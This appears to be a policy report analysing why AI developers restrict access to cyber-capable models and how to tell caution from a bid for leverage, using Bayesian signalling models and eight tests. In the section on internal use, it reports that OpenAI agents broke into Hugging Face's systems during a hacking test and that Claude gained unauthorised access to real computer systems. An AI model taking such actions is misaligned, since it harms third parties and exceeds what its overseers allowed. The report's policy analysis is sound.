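Under the new policy, Claude's apps send flagged requests to an Opus model and show the user which model answered. Companies that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. Anthropic warned that the safeguard would now flag more harmless requests, because a filter that attackers can probe has to block a wider range of requests. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

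The weaker model, Opus 4.8, is still a considerable help. One of Anthropic's tests has a model speed up the code that trains a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, made the code about 70 times faster on average, while Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test exaggerates what either model could do for a real training run, but it suggests that sending a rival back to Opus 4.8 would slow it rather than stop it.

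Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the quick change but thought it had not restored trust. Ball seems to have been angrier about the secrecy, because by Mowshowitz's account he soon came to see Anthropic's other safeguards as crude but basically necessary. Both men had reason to be pleased with the correction, which almost completely answered the first complaint, though Anthropic had conceded nothing on the second.

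### The complaint that the limit existed

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, argued for that view. He wrote that if people really want to slow down AI that improves itself, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else should have access to it. The others could then catch up, but the frontier would not advance. Anthropic had done the reverse, by keeping this use for itself and denying it to others. Howard didn't want to slow AI research down, but was arguing about what Anthropic should do if it believed its own warning.

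Howard's claim that the frontier would stay where it was "by definition" is too strong. The leading laboratory could still make progress with older tools, and a rival using the leader's best model might overtake it and push the frontier forward. His plan would also need a way to check what the leading laboratory did in private. Even so, he identified the weak point in Anthropic's case. If the danger is that AI will speed up the most advanced AI research, the leading laboratory's own use of AI is an obvious place to start.

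In its June essay, Anthropic said that a slowdown would probably be good and that it expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in the lead, and the new leader might be less careful. By this reasoning, Anthropic should keep using its best model and avoid helping less cautious developers catch up.

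The reply is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic being a safer leader than whoever would replace it. OpenAI, Google or a Chinese lab could make the same argument about itself and conclude that it should keep accelerating while its competitors slowed down. Anthropic may be right about its own caution, but rivals have no particular reason to take its word for it, and the restriction gave them no way to show that they were careful too.

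Mowshowitz's defence was simpler. He thought it reasonable for any company to stop customers from using its product to build a competing one, and he accepted that Anthropic's motives were probably partly commercial. Many businesses have such rules. But he was defending the limit as ordinary self-interest, while Anthropic had presented it as a safety measure.

The limit did fairly little to shut out competitors. OpenAI and Google had strong models, and anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5. The limit probably mattered more to smaller developers and people building open models, who rely on tools they can buy. They are also the least likely to challenge Anthropic's lead soon.

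### The limit in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has kept the limit. Its help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". The limit is easy to miss in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, because the summary gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the original substitute, and the user still sees a notice.

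Anthropic's examples still include training infrastructure and chip design, but now also include writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations, for "certain non-standard chips", which it does not name. The wording would fit developers in China who cannot buy Nvidia's best products and have to adapt their software to domestic chips, which would be consistent with the stated focus on foreign adversaries.

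Anthropic also charges for some requests that this filter blocks before Fable has written anything. It does the same with its biology and distillation filters, and says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says these three filters make the fewest mistakes. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free.

A bigger difference is who can get an exemption. Security workers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists to a similar one for the life sciences. A company that tests other people's defences can therefore prove that it is trustworthy and get help with writing attacks. Anthropic describes no such programme for developing AI models, so even an AI laboratory with excellent safeguards has no published way to get Fable's help with its training infrastructure.

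Anthropic may well have been sincere about the danger. It had written about the risk months earlier, and it disclosed the hidden limit itself when it could probably have kept quiet. But the cyber safeguards are aimed at criminals, most of whom don't want to compete with Anthropic, while anyone building a frontier language model is almost by definition a competitor. Apart from researchers it restricts by mistake, the limit affects only competitors, and Anthropic's own researchers can still use the model for the restricted work.

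## Why is the motive hard to infer from the restriction?

Anthropic's limit on AI research affected almost only competitors, which made commercial self-interest easy to suspect. But the restriction on Mythos Preview kept out both criminals and competitors. A company that feared attacks would have imposed it, and so would a company that wanted power over its rivals. An outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on evidence, to work out how much an action that either company would take reveals about its motive.

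### A model with two kinds of developer

Suppose every developer is either cautious, restricting dangerous models to prevent harm, or strategic, restricting them to gain leverage. An observer with no other information gives each possibility a 50% chance. A cautious developer has a 95% chance of restricting a dangerous model, while a strategic one has an 80% chance, since it may sometimes prefer to sell to everyone at once. These probabilities and the others below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

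Of 100 cautious developers, 95 would restrict the model, and of 100 strategic ones, 80 would. The chance that a developer is cautious, given that it restricts its model, is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 80) ≈ 0.54

An observer learns almost nothing about a developer's motive from the restriction. Defenders often point out that a careful company would restrict a dangerous model, and critics reply that an ambitious one would too, and both are right. Evidence favours one explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the other. Here the probability of a restriction is 0.95 for a careful company and 0.80 for an ambitious one, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

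An unrestricted release would have been stronger evidence of the developer's motive. Only 5 of the cautious developers would release the model to everyone, compared with 20 of the strategic ones, so the chance that the developer was cautious would drop from 50% to 20%. A developer can lose far more trust by releasing a dangerous model than the small amount it gains by restricting one.

Suppose the developer can take a further step that would defeat a strategic developer's purpose, such as giving an independent panel the final say over who gets access. A cautious developer takes this step with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, whether or not they have restricted the model. Of the developers that restricted it, 57 cautious ones and 8 strategic ones would then take the step, so the chance that a developer who does both is cautious rises to 57 ÷ 65, or about 0.88. If the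 developer restricts the model but doesn't take the step, the chance falls to about 0.35. The four in ten cautious developers who decline, perhaps because they think a panel would be too slow, would then look more likely to be strategic than cautious.

The result also depends on what the observer believed beforehand:

| Initial chance that the developer is cautious | After it restricts the model | After it also takes the further step |
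|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 64% |
| 50% | 54% | 88% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

The restriction does not bring a sceptic and an admirer any closer to agreement. This may be why people who already distrusted Anthropic and those who already admired it could both feel vindicated by Mythos.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A cautious developer and a strategic one would both say they had restricted a model for safety. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its motive for restricting Mythos was purely safety. That may be true, but the statement alone should hardly change anyone's view of the motive.

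Economists have studied the same problem in hiring, where every applicant claims to be capable. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example with two groups of workers, one worth a wage of 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but it can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.5 units keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than earning 1 without the education. A less productive worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so takes the wage of 1 instead. The employer can now tell the groups apart, although education doesn't make anyone better at the job in this example.

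If the employer asked for only half a unit of education, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. The same would happen if education cost both groups the same. Education is informative because it costs one group more than the other. A costly signal, in this sense, is an action that reveals motive because it would cost someone with the other motive too much.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. It uses the term more loosely, for statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or financial price if the sender goes back on them, and it describes four kinds:

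- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building facilities for testing models.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with a commitment to keep verifying what a system does.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later, depending on how it behaves.

One of the brief's examples was Anthropic's first chatbot. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back to avoid starting a race. NDTV reported that Anthropic lost the market lead as a result. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought the loss made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

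Amodei has since described other sacrifices. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he said that cutting off customers in China had cost several hundred million dollars, a significant share of revenue at the time, and that withholding Mythos had also hurt the company commercially.

If these accounts are accurate, Anthropic is willing to give up money. That is evidence against greed, but much weaker evidence against ambition, because a developer that wants power over rivals and governments will also give up sales to get it. Leaving the Chinese market, for example, would have suited a company that wanted influence in Washington.

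An ambitious actor may even be willing to sacrifice more than a cautious one to be trusted. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained state and an aggressive one would both want to avoid being attacked before they had the technology. But the aggressive state would gain more from being trusted, because it would later exploit its position. It would therefore match any unrecoverable sacrifice the restrained state made.

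Companies can face a similar problem. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to a cautious developer and $500 million to a strategic one, which expects the reputation to keep regulators away while it takes over a market. Both would make a gesture that cost $100 million to earn that reputation, but only the strategic developer would make one that cost $300 million.

A promise that carries a penalty only if broken is a better signal, because a cautious developer expects to keep it. But Patell and Guest warn that the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and that this gain could become enormous if AI makes its owner powerful enough. They also warn that intentions change as decision-makers are replaced or as power comes within reach. Amodei described a mild version of this risk at Anthropic. He told Bloomberg that the company's makeup was changing very fast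 and that recruits from large technology firms would repeat the habits they knew unless someone taught them otherwise. He spends about half his time talking to staff about the company's culture. Someone who correctly judged Anthropic to be cautious in April 2026 would therefore have to keep checking whether it still was.

### When the two kinds look most alike

Some circumstances make cautious and strategic developers behave even more alike than the model assumes. Most of them were present when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

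Caution and strategic leverage are hardest to tell apart when safety and profit favour the same action. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's safety policies regularly match its business interests, which he called "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". For instance, when the company released Fable 5, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers who had been promised that it would keep none. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. Thompson pointed out that such data is also very valuable for improving models, and that no safeguard, such as storage with a third party, would stop Anthropic from later deciding to train on it.

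Amodei gave Bloomberg a more innocent explanation. He said Anthropic had chosen a business model compatible with its values, selling mainly to companies, because a firm whose business conflicts with its values ends up betraying them or becoming irrelevant. This is sensible management, but it makes Anthropic's priorities harder for outsiders to judge. They learn most about a company's priorities when it has to choose between safety and profit, and Amodei says Anthropic has arranged to face fewer of those choices.

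Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's claims when only the developer can test the danger. The British government's tests of Mythos partly solved that problem, but independent testing can only expose a developer that exaggerates. If the model is dangerous, the tests will confirm it whether the developer is cautious or strategic, and a strategic developer will then have a better excuse for the restriction.

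Sometimes the developer can't safely publish its evidence, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. A developer whose evidence includes many real attacks and one with only a few weak examples can therefore both refuse to publish on security grounds. CSET noted the same tension between being transparent enough to send a credible signal and protecting security.

When no rival has a comparable model, a restriction prevents the most harm and gives the developer the most leverage, so cautious and strategic developers both have their strongest reasons to restrict. Once a rival sells a similar model to everyone, both reasons weaken, and there is less reason to suspect that a developer that still turns customers away is seeking leverage.

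The model's largest simplification is that each developer has a single motive. A company contains researchers who fear disaster and sales staff with targets, and one person may have both concerns. People also find it easier to believe in a danger when acting on it helps their employer. Thompson thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe their safety arguments, and that this is why the arguments work so well. If he is right, the company's private messages would show real fear of misuse, but even they would not show whether commercial interest had influenced which fears the company acted on.

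Thompson goes too far when he concludes that Anthropic's leadership "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone". His evidence is that the company insists on deciding how others use its models and limits their use for AI research, but a company that only feared its competitors' models might have done both. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is also critical of Anthropic, but more careful. It complains that Anthropic dropped a binding commitment as its valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion, which is a fair complaint whatever the motive was. It also complains that Anthropic called for a slowdown three days after moving to go public. But the author declines to call the warnings marketing, because intentions are "the one thing a timeline cannot show you".

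### Sam Altman and "fear-based marketing"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, popularized the strategic interpretation of Anthropic's limits on Mythos when he accused the company of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast in April 2026. About ten days later, on 30 April, he announced that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5-Cyber first "to critical cyber defenders". According to TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, applicants had to submit their credentials and explain how they planned to use the model.

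Altman's accusation was weak evidence of a strategic motive. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers, and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer had called Anthropic elitist in a leaked memo and alleged that it overstated its revenue by billions. A competitor would probably make the accusation whether or not it was true. If the probability of Altman making it was 0.9 if Anthropic was being strategic and 0.8 if it was being cautious, an observer who considered the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of a strategic motive only from 50% to 53%.

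OpenAI's own restriction is slightly better evidence, though more of the danger than of anyone's motive. OpenAI had just mocked a rival for limiting access, which gave it a reason not to limit access itself, but it did anyway. This suggests that its staff took the risk seriously. OpenAI may also have seen how much attention Mythos attracted and wanted some of its own. Neither explanation reveals much about why Anthropic had acted three weeks earlier, since both companies could have been cautious or both could have been marketing.

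OpenAI also restricted a model, so Altman can't have objected to restricting dangerous models as such, unless he was prepared to apply that objection to his own company. He may have objected to Anthropic's rhetoric or its private list of partners. OpenAI took applications and offered the public GPT-5.5 with safeguards, but it still decided who got the less restricted model. It also stood to gain politically. By early May, according to Axios, it was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies sign up for its programme.

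Amodei told Bloomberg that competitors sometimes "copy us while they're attacking us". He was describing a "race to the top", in which the industry follows Anthropic's good example. The facts fit this flattering explanation about as well as they fit another, that competitors are imitating a successful publicity campaign.

A developer may restrict a model at someone else's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the US government had reportedly requested OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models. In such a case, the government's motives explain the restriction better than the developer's do.

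### A shortage of computing power

Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos partly because it could not have served many more customers. The best evidence is a draft blog post about the model that an error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed in March 2026, before the announcement. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the draft Anthropic warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, planned to give defenders a head start, and described the model as not yet ready for general release. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" in the draft and promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

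The draft supports both explanations. Anthropic had planned to favour defenders before it faced any public criticism, so it did not invent the safety reason afterwards. But cost was also holding back a general release in March, which makes it hard to believe that safety was the only motive in April. Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it reveals less about motive than a private memo would.

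Other evidence confirms that capacity was tight. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it could bring in billions of dollars more in revenue if its own employees stopped using its models, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The shortage was therefore partly a choice, since Anthropic preferred to use some of its computing for research. In late April a White House official cited lack of capacity as one reason for opposing wider access to Mythos. The Next Web cited a CNBC report that Anthropic was raising money partly to pay for the infrastructure to expand Mythos.

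The possibility of a computing shortage makes the restriction even less informative about motive. Suppose an observer thinks caution, strategy and a shortage are equally likely to be the main reason, and that a developer short of computing would restrict its model with probability 0.9. Seeing the restriction then raises the probability of caution only from 33% to 36%. A developer short of computing also loses little by withholding a model. This makes Amodei's claim that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic harder to believe for the weeks when capacity was shortest, although he said that more computing "might just take a month or two" to arrange.

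A computing shortage should nevertheless lead to a different kind of restriction. A developer short of computing needs to limit total use, which it can do with high prices, quotas or a waiting list. It has no reason to care who the users are. Anthropic did charge a high price for Mythos Preview, but it also chose its users by name and gave most small users no way to apply, even though a researcher who wanted the model for an afternoon would have needed very little capacity. It then offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, which would be a strange choice if computing were scarce.

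Timing could also separate the explanations. A developer limited by computing capacity should widen access when it gets more, even if its safeguards are no better, while one limited by safety concerns should keep access narrow even when it has idle chips. But both conditions had changed by June. Anthropic had built new safeguards, and it priced Fable 5 at 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the newer model was cheaper to run. Records of Anthropic's spare computing capacity in April and May would help show how much the shortage mattered.

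A shortage of computing power can't explain why Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5 after June while selling Fable 5 to anyone. The two shared one underlying model, so a request to either should have needed about the same amount of computing.

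## Which tests separate responsible gating from leverage?

A developer's decision to restrict a model reveals little about its motive, but the way it runs the restriction can reveal more. A company that only wants to stop attacks has no use for secret criteria or favoured customers, while a company that wants leverage would lose something by giving them up. Eight tests can help to bring out the difference:

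1. Outsiders can check the evidence of danger.
2. The limit covers the dangerous uses and little else.
3. The developer publishes its eligibility rules and applies them alike to rivals, investors and customers.
4. The developer limits its own internal use.
5. The developer states the conditions for wider access in advance and keeps to them.
6. The developer gives up some of what it could gain from the restriction.
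7. A refused applicant gets reasons and a review by someone else.
8. Users can see the restriction.

Nobody has proposed these eight tests as a set before this report. The eligibility and wider-access tests adapt questions from Garg, Chernow, Dev and Davis, four Comcast employees who wrote for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. The internal-use test comes from Jeremy Howard's challenge to Anthropic, and the visibility test comes from Nathan Lambert and other critics of Fable 5's hidden limit. The other four are new, although the one about giving up gains applies the economists' idea of a costly signal.

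Garg and his three colleagues call for public rules on early access to models with strong hacking skills. They base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers warn a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. Before this became standard, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately and vendors sometimes denied them. Garg and his colleagues argue that predictable rules led to faster repairs, and that access to AI models needs similar rules. They would favour organisations whose disruption would harm the economy or public safety. Those organisations presumably include Comcast, so Garg and his colleagues are not neutral.

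### Evidence that outsiders can check

If outsiders can test the model, a developer that exaggerates its danger risks being exposed. Testing also takes some control away from a power-seeking developer when the danger is real, because outsiders can tell when rivals have caught up and the reason for the restriction has weakened.

Such a developer could still appear open by choosing friendly testers, forbidding them to publish, or lending them a weaker version. The version matters a lot, since AISI's second copy of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack twice as often as its first. *Model access for third parties*, an essay on LessWrong, says the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give evaluators adequate access, including access to the version with the fewest safety measures where appropriate. It adds that METR reported getting "railfree" access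 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

A cautious developer needs to keep unfixed flaws secret, but it can still publish totals and let a trusted institute test the model in confidence.

The evidence for restricting Fable 5 was stronger for hacking than for AI research. AISI tested the model's hacking ability, and both AISI and participants in a bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for finding weaknesses) attacked its cyber safeguards. On AI research, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it was "uncertain about the severity of these risks", and METR's tests were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was still much worse at it than the company's human engineers.

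### A limit no wider than the danger

A broad restriction gives a developer more leverage because more people need its permission for more kinds of work. If the restriction covers only attacks on computer systems, a rival or a customer can still buy access to the model for any other use.

Even so, a cautious developer will often block too much. Suppose, for illustration, that customers send a million requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 95 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones. A fairly accurate filter can therefore still block mostly innocent people. A developer facing a new danger may not have a filter at all, which was roughly Anthropic's position in April.

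How the limit changes is more informative. A developer that blocks too much out of caution should block less as its filters improve. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, which lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the riskier requests that Fable 5 blocked.

A limit can also look narrow because it affects little traffic. Anthropic's limit on AI research affected little traffic, but it fell almost entirely on organisations whose work might compete with Anthropic's. Outsiders therefore need to know whose requests a filter blocks as well as how many.

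### Eligibility rules that apply to everyone

Garg and his colleagues wrote that when a developer picks its users privately, excluded organisations have to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships". In *Cut off*, Leicht described start-ups and allied governments scrolling through Glasswing's partners and finding only "a limited selection of U.S.-based corporations". Published rules make it harder for a developer to reward friends, because a refused company can compare itself with those that got in.

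Anthropic now publishes fairly exact requirements for Red Team Access, the middle tier of its Cyber Verification Program. As Anthropic explains on its help page, a security firm needs one of four proofs:

- authority to assign official identification numbers to software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- recent credit for finding a flaw
- a recognised accreditation for testing security

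A smaller firm without any of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for instance through an outside audit or a bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

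A firm can check most of the requirements itself before applying, which makes favouritism harder to hide. But Anthropic warns that meeting them "doesn't guarantee approval", so it keeps some discretion.

OpenAI publishes only broad criteria for Daybreak, with no comparable list of proofs. It says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access. A large customer may still get a more sympathetic hearing, however. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, but OpenAI acknowledges that some may have access "as an exception", without explaining how they got it.

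Anthropic made a larger exception for Glasswing's members, who entered Specialized Access, the narrowest tier, without new approval for current models. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let them do. The original partners, several of them Anthropic shareholders, therefore kept a privilege they had received before these rules existed.

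Google is one of those partners, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply exclude rivals. But Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it, so its inclusion is a poor test of how Anthropic would treat a rival it didn't need. Approval rates for competitors, investors and other applicants would be better evidence, but neither company includes them in its published rules.

A cautious developer might keep its criteria private because impostors could tailor their applications to them, or because it had to choose its first partners in a hurry. It can publish the criteria and still guard against impostors by keeping its fraud checks secret. Haste was a reasonable excuse for not publishing them in April, but it would be a poor one now.

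### Limits on the developer's own use

A developer's technical leverage comes from internal use, so a developer that wants such leverage would give up the most by passing this test. Both companies have accepted some limits, though mostly to prevent accidents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

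Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on regular risk reports. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), in April the company let the trust that helps choose its board request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it to. None of the logged changes caps how much staff may use a model for research.

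In practice, the companies did more than these rules might suggest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model showed new kinds of failure in limited use. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls.

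OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what OpenAI gave up. The company stopped some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and set up monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the work it checked. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

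Anthropic took similar steps after reporting that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff use. Earlier in the year the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features.

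These measures were expensive, and they reduce the danger from a misbehaving model. They reduce the developer's advantage much less, because staff can resume using the model for research once the controls are in place. In the earlier example, six months of exclusive use put a developer 1.8 months further ahead of its rivals. Stopping all research for two weeks would cancel about a quarter of that gain, but OpenAI stopped only some of its training.

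A developer can also announce internal safeguards that have large gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but outsiders could hardly have discovered it otherwise.

A cautious developer has good reasons to keep using a dangerous model. Its staff need the model to test safeguards and find flaws, and if the developer stops while others continue, a less careful rival might take the lead. But testing justifies only some uses. A developer could let staff use the model for defensive and safety work but not to develop its successor, and have an outside auditor check the records. OpenAI took a small step in this direction when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move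 to its newly secured systems.

### Conditions for wider access

A developer that wants leverage would like to decide for itself when a restriction ends. If it names a condition that others can check, it loses that choice once it has met the condition.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it set no standard that safeguards had to meet before a wider release, but it promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed. It published its first update after 45 days, but didn't include a total for the partners' fixes. In June the trade publication IDM reported that Anthropic planned to open Mythos-class capabilities to more organisations through the Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic did so in October.

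On 1 September, OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first, and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Blue customers are still waiting for the promised access, and OpenAI has given neither a date nor a condition for it.

A developer can also rewrite a condition when it becomes inconvenient. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that policy with a more flexible one in February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

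Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This policy is consistent with judging a release by its marginal risk, but it would also suit a strategic developer, because a restriction loses most of its commercial value once a rival sells a similar model.

A cautious developer may have to change its conditions when it learns something new. OpenAI was right to delay Astra if its tests revealed a greater danger than it had expected. Outsiders can judge such a change more easily if the developer announces and explains it before acting on it.

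### Giving up some of the gain

An ambitious company often spends money to look trustworthy, so the size of a donation is a poor guide to motive. A developer reveals more about its motive when it gives up an advantage it gains from the restriction itself, such as control over access, a research lead or private knowledge of flaws.

A developer sacrifices little by giving away credits for its own model. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that Anthropic's $35 million fund for defenders consists of credits for Claude. If each dollar of credits cost Anthropic 40 cents to supply, an invented figure, the fund would cost it $14 million. The credits also get defenders used to Anthropic's product. Credits made up most of what Anthropic offered at Glasswing's launch too, although volunteer maintainers were short of people more than software.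 OpenAI's larger offer to defenders also consists of credits.

Pricing is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic charges approved users no more than the public, so it gives up a premium that some of them would probably pay. OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Cyber, but that may partly reflect a higher cost of serving it.

Giving up control would be stronger evidence of caution. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might be the best home for such projects in the medium term, but the company gives up nothing until it acts on that suggestion. A cautious developer might still refuse to hand over control because it doubted the new body's competence or needed the income to pay for computing and safety work. Many careful companies would therefore fail this test, so failing it is only weak evidence against a company.

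### Reasons and review for refused applicants

If a developer has to explain its refusals, a rival can use the explanations to show that it treated similar applicants differently. If someone outside the original decision can reverse a refusal, the developer loses some control over who gets access. A developer that applies its rules honestly should have no objection to either requirement except the cost.

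OpenAI gives rejected applicants very little recourse. In August, it stated that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". It has since relaxed this slightly and now lets an applicant try again if the verification process offers another attempt. If the applicant remains ineligible, support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

The lack of review matters because OpenAI has made mistakes. It admitted that a technical error in its verification process had caused it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, and it told them to reapply without promising to restore their access. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes one of these cases. The user had access for more than a month, lost it, reapplied as instructed and was then ineligible. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed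 Verification after Persona verification* describes a user who asked whether OpenAI had compared its own record with the result from Persona, the identity-checking service, and could not get an answer. Two complaints don't show how common such cases are, but a reviewer with access to the records could have settled both.

Anthropic's rules are more generous in some respects. The company aims to decide most applications within two days or two weeks, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Someone who applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic finishes its review. But reapplying is not an appeal, because the rules don't guarantee reasons for a refusal or a different reviewer.

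In early October Anthropic at least listed general grounds for refusal. These included an organisation's main business, difficulty verifying the organisation, the risk that a government might compel it to share access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic later rewrote the page, and the new version had the detailed evidence requirements but not this list.

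Anthropic can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition gives customers some protection, but Anthropic alone decides whether they have broken the rules. OpenAI removes individuals who no longer meet its account-security requirements. They can fix the problem and reapply, but they aren't guaranteed to get back in.

The US government and Anthropic review each application for Specialized Access together, with no target date. Officials add a second opinion, but because they take part in the original decision, a refused applicant has nobody new to turn to. Their involvement also doesn't guarantee clear rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* criticized the government's separate process for examining new models for running eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines.

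A cautious developer may keep its reasons vague because a detailed refusal shows an impostor what to fix. It could still tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, their work or their security controls, and let someone outside the approval team check the decision. A form letter would not count as an explanation, and a reviewer who reports to the approval team's manager would not count as independent.

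### Restrictions that users can see

A customer who sees a restriction can complain, apply for an exemption or use a competitor's model for that task. A hidden restriction prevents all three, so it is useful to a developer that wants to slow its rivals without losing their business.

Anthropic's original limit on AI research clearly failed this test, because Anthropic disclosed it to users only in general terms in the system card. A general disclosure is the easiest way to appear to pass. Notices at the time of the request are much more useful, and Anthropic added them within days.

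OpenAI usually shows a message or an error code when a cyber safeguard blocks a request, and it may tell users when a different model has answered. It has also announced that it applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, but it did not promise to tell the people affected.

Attackers can learn from visible blocks, so a cautious developer has a reason to hide them. It can tell users that a limit applied but not which words triggered it, which gives attackers less to learn from. If it still needs to hide a limit for a short time, it could let an outside body check how often the limit applies and to whom.

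### The four cases compared

The table shows Glasswing and Fable 5 as they were at launch, and the two current programmes as they are in December 2026. The judgments on internal use apply to the whole company, since neither programme covers the company's own staff.

| Test | Glasswing, April | Fable 5, June | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence outsiders can check | Partly: chosen examples, then British tests | Yes for hacking, little for AI research | Partly: METR tested Sol, but OpenAI rated its Critical models itself | Partly: AISI tested Mythos 5, and Anthropic published its own scores for 5.2 |
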